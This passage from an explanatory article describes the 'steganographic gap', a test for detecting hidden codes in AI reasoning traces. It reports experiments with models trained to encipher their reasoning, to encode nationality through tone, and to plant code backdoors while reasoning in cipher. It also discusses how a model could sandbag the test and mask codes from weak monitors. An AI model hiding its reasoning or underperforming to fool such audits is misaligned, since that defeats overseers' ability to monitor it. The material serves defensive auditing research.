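| 0% | 0.00 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| 30% | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| 70% | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| 90% | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The gap grows steadily, as expected. It grows slowest for coin flips, probably because a trace mentions the final state more than once and the sentinel needs only one readable mention. This result tests the arithmetic more than it tests detection, since the researchers applied the cipher themselves and the suspect model never had to read it.

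The measured gap also depends on what the readers are asked. When the researchers left numbers as digits, the sentinel could still find the answers to the multiple-choice questions among the ciphered words. Even with every word in cipher, the normalised gap was only about 0.09. They then inserted a remark such as "I am in evaluation mode" into half the traces and asked whether each trace contained one. The receiver was right 87% of the time and the sentinel 49%, no better than guessing, so the normalised gap was 1. An auditor who asked only about the answers would have almost completely missed this difference between the readers.

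If the gap measures information the sentinel cannot read, helping the sentinel read the traces should reduce the gap. The researchers lengthened the sentinel's reasoning about the coin-flip traces by repeatedly adding the word "Wait". The gap shrank, and the sentinel more often decoded "Sun" as heads and "Moon" as tails.

They also trained a paraphraser, rewarding it for closing the gap and penalising it for making the receiver's answers worse. The sentinel's gain rose from 0.04 to 0.48, while the receiver's stayed at 0.51, so the normalised gap fell from 0.93 to 0.06. A paraphraser trained only to preserve the receiver's answers left the gap at 0.91. The successful paraphraser had in effect learned to decode, which avoids the main weakness of ordinary paraphrasing. But it did so for a known code on one simple task, and its training needed a sentinel and questions with known answers.

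### A cue that anyone can read

In a second loan experiment, a model learned through reinforcement learning to describe Welsh applicants positively and English applicants negatively, without mentioning their nationality. It then made about 90% of decisions correctly, compared with 70% for the financial rule alone. The tone is a kind of code, but any competent reader can pick it up.

The untrained base model served as the sentinel. With the summary, both models predicted the decision correctly 88% of the time. The suspect model gained 11 points from the summary, and the normalised gap was −1, so the sentinel, which started from a lower score, must have gained about 22. The summary did not help either model name the applicant's nationality.

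The lack of a positive gap here is correct, because nothing in the summary was private. But that doesn't make the summary harmless, since the decisions still depended on nationality. An auditor looking for discrimination would need a different test, such as changing the nationality in an application and checking whether the decision changes.

What counts as private also depends on how the sentinel was trained. In the paraphrasing experiments, one planted code likewise described the same facts favourably or unfavourably. The sentinel was right 72% of the time and the receiver 100%. That sentinel had learned to make decisions from 1,500 ordinary summaries, in which the financial facts mattered and a favourable tone did not reveal nationality. It may have been able to detect the tone, but it had not been trained to rely on it.

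### What the test takes for granted

The auditor must be able to copy a trace and give it to both readers. This is usually easy for text, provided the model's owner releases the full chain of thought and lets the auditor insert it into a new run. The auditor must also be able to observe safely how the readers respond, which for an agent may require a sandbox.

The test can detect hidden information only if that information affects the answers given during the test. If a model stores an instruction for next month, a question about today's task will probably not reveal it. Anwar and colleagues also prove that a gap can be zero because the test leaves out something the model will see later. Suppose the correct action depends on whether a hidden bit matches a signal on a web page. Even a receiver who can decode the bit can't use it without the page, but when the test includes the page, only that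 receiver can work out the correct action.

A related proof shows that for any finite list of questions, some hidden message will go undetected by all of them. The message must be irrelevant to every question on the list, so adding questions never makes evasion easier. For example, a company's hidden watermark may identify which model wrote a text but help with none of the auditor's questions. The steganographic gap would then be zero, even though a classical detector might find the watermark. But a single hidden bit can produce a large gap if an important decision depends on it.

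The receiver also needs to benefit from the trace. Current models can solve some problems without writing anything down, so the receiver's score on those problems may be close to perfect before it sees the trace. The normalised gap is divided by the gain from the trace, so it becomes unstable when that gain is small and undefined when it is zero. The auditor has to choose problems on which written reasoning clearly helps, and these become harder to find as models improve.

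Finally, a model that recognises the test could underperform with the trace to reduce its gain. Ignoring the trace might look suspicious, so it would do best to match the sentinel's gain. The researchers suggest keeping the sentinel's identity secret or using several sentinels to make it harder to guess how much to underperform.

### When the sentinel is a poor match

A sentinel that is too weak can create a gap even when nothing is hidden. In an example from the paper, the answer is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the trace is a number equal to the answer plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A receiver that answers 1 whenever the number exceeds 0.5 is right 69% of the time. A sentinel that can't learn this rule and always answers 1 is right 50% of the time, so the gap is 19 points even though the trace contains no code.

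Using a weak sentinel can also mask a code, because any readable help can raise a weak sentinel's accuracy more. On school mathematics, plain traces raised the receiver's accuracy by 59 points, from 32% to 91%, and a smaller sentinel's by 78 points, from 15% to 93%, so the gap was −19 points. With a quarter of the words in cipher, the gap was still slightly negative, so an auditor who looked only for positive gaps would have concluded that this sentinel could read everything useful.

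Unfamiliar writing can have a similar effect. For the heading code in the loan experiments, the sentinel was right only 48% of the time because the summaries were longer and more analytical than those it had trained on. Its accuracy rose to 65% when it rewrote each summary in its own style before deciding, so about a third of the apparent 52-point gap came from the unfamiliar style.

A capable sentinel may also refuse to help. In the most realistic experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher while it planted backdoors in programs. The question was which secret input would trigger the backdoor:

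| Ciphered training examples | Receiver's gain | GPT-4.1 sentinel's gain | GPT-5 sentinel's gain | Normalised gap with GPT-4.1 | Normalised gap with GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 48 points | 52 points | 33 points | −0.11 | 0.32 |
| 5,000 | 87 points | 78 points | 30 points | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| 6,000 | 24 points | 19 points | 0 points | 0.20 | 1.00 |

The ordinary GPT-4.1 could read most of what the fine-tuned version had written. Although GPT-5 is newer, it often returned an empty reply when given the cipher, perhaps because of its safety training. Much of its gap therefore reflects a refusal to answer.

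The last row also shows why an auditor should report the gap in points as well as the normalised gap. Between 5,000 and 6,000 examples, GPT-5's normalised gap rose from 0.65 to 1.00, but the gap in points fell from 56 to 24 because the receiver became much worse at recovering the secret. The published rates in that row are consistent with a sample of 17 traces, so they are weak evidence of a trend.

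Using several sentinels helps separate these explanations. A gap that persists with capable, cooperative sentinels from different model families is better evidence of a code than a gap found with only one. The auditor can also test beforehand whether the sentinel and the receiver benefit equally from ordinary explanations written by people. If the suspect is the most capable model in existence, however, there may be no equally capable trusted model, and some of the gap may always come from that difference.

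### Combining cheap screening with the gap

The classical test is a special case of the steganographic gap. Let the question be whether a text contains a hidden message, with half the texts stego. Assume that the receiver always knows and that the sentinel is the best possible detector. The receiver's accuracy then rises from 50% to 100%, a gain of 50 points. The sentinel's rises from 50% to 1 − P_E, where P_E is its average error. The normalised gap is therefore

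1 − (0.5 − P_E) / 0.5 = 2P_E.

An average error of 15% corresponds to a gap of 0.30, and a perfectly secure scheme, with an error of 50%, has a gap of 1. The auditor still needs known covers to answer this question, so the result doesn't solve the missing-reference problem.

Anwar and colleagues suggest screening with statistical methods that need little compute, then using the gap for closer examination. They did not test the combination, but a calculation illustrates what it could save. The gap is calculated from four accuracies, each with a standard error of at most 0.5/√n for n traces. If the errors are independent, the gap's standard error is at most 1/√n.

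Suppose that 10% of a model's traces contain a code, and that on those traces the receiver gains 50 points more than the sentinel. Averaged over all traces, the gap is 5 points, and detecting it at three standard errors takes 3,600 traces. If screening can select a group in which 40% of traces contain the code, the gap in that group is 20 points, and 225 traces are enough. An audit might then proceed as follows:

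1. Calculate cheap statistics for all traces, such as perplexity, the share of unusual tokens and patterns in the formatting. Compare them with traces from an earlier version of the model, and treat anything unusual only as a reason to look more closely.
2. Measure the gap on the flagged traces and on a random sample of the rest. The random sample is needed because a well-hidden code leaves nothing for the screening to find.
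3. If there is a gap, repeat the test with stronger sentinels, give them more time to think, and let them rewrite the text in their own style.
4. If the gap remains, alter the suspected feature, such as the type of list, and see whether the receiver loses its advantage. The value-corruption check that Schulz and colleagues used can then help establish whether the model relies on the hidden values as it reasons.

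Screening for unusual traces may mainly select difficult problems, on which a slightly weaker sentinel falls further behind even if the reasoning is in plain language. The auditor should therefore compare flagged and unflagged traces from problems of similar difficulty. If the gap is equally large in both groups, the unusual features probably did not cause it.
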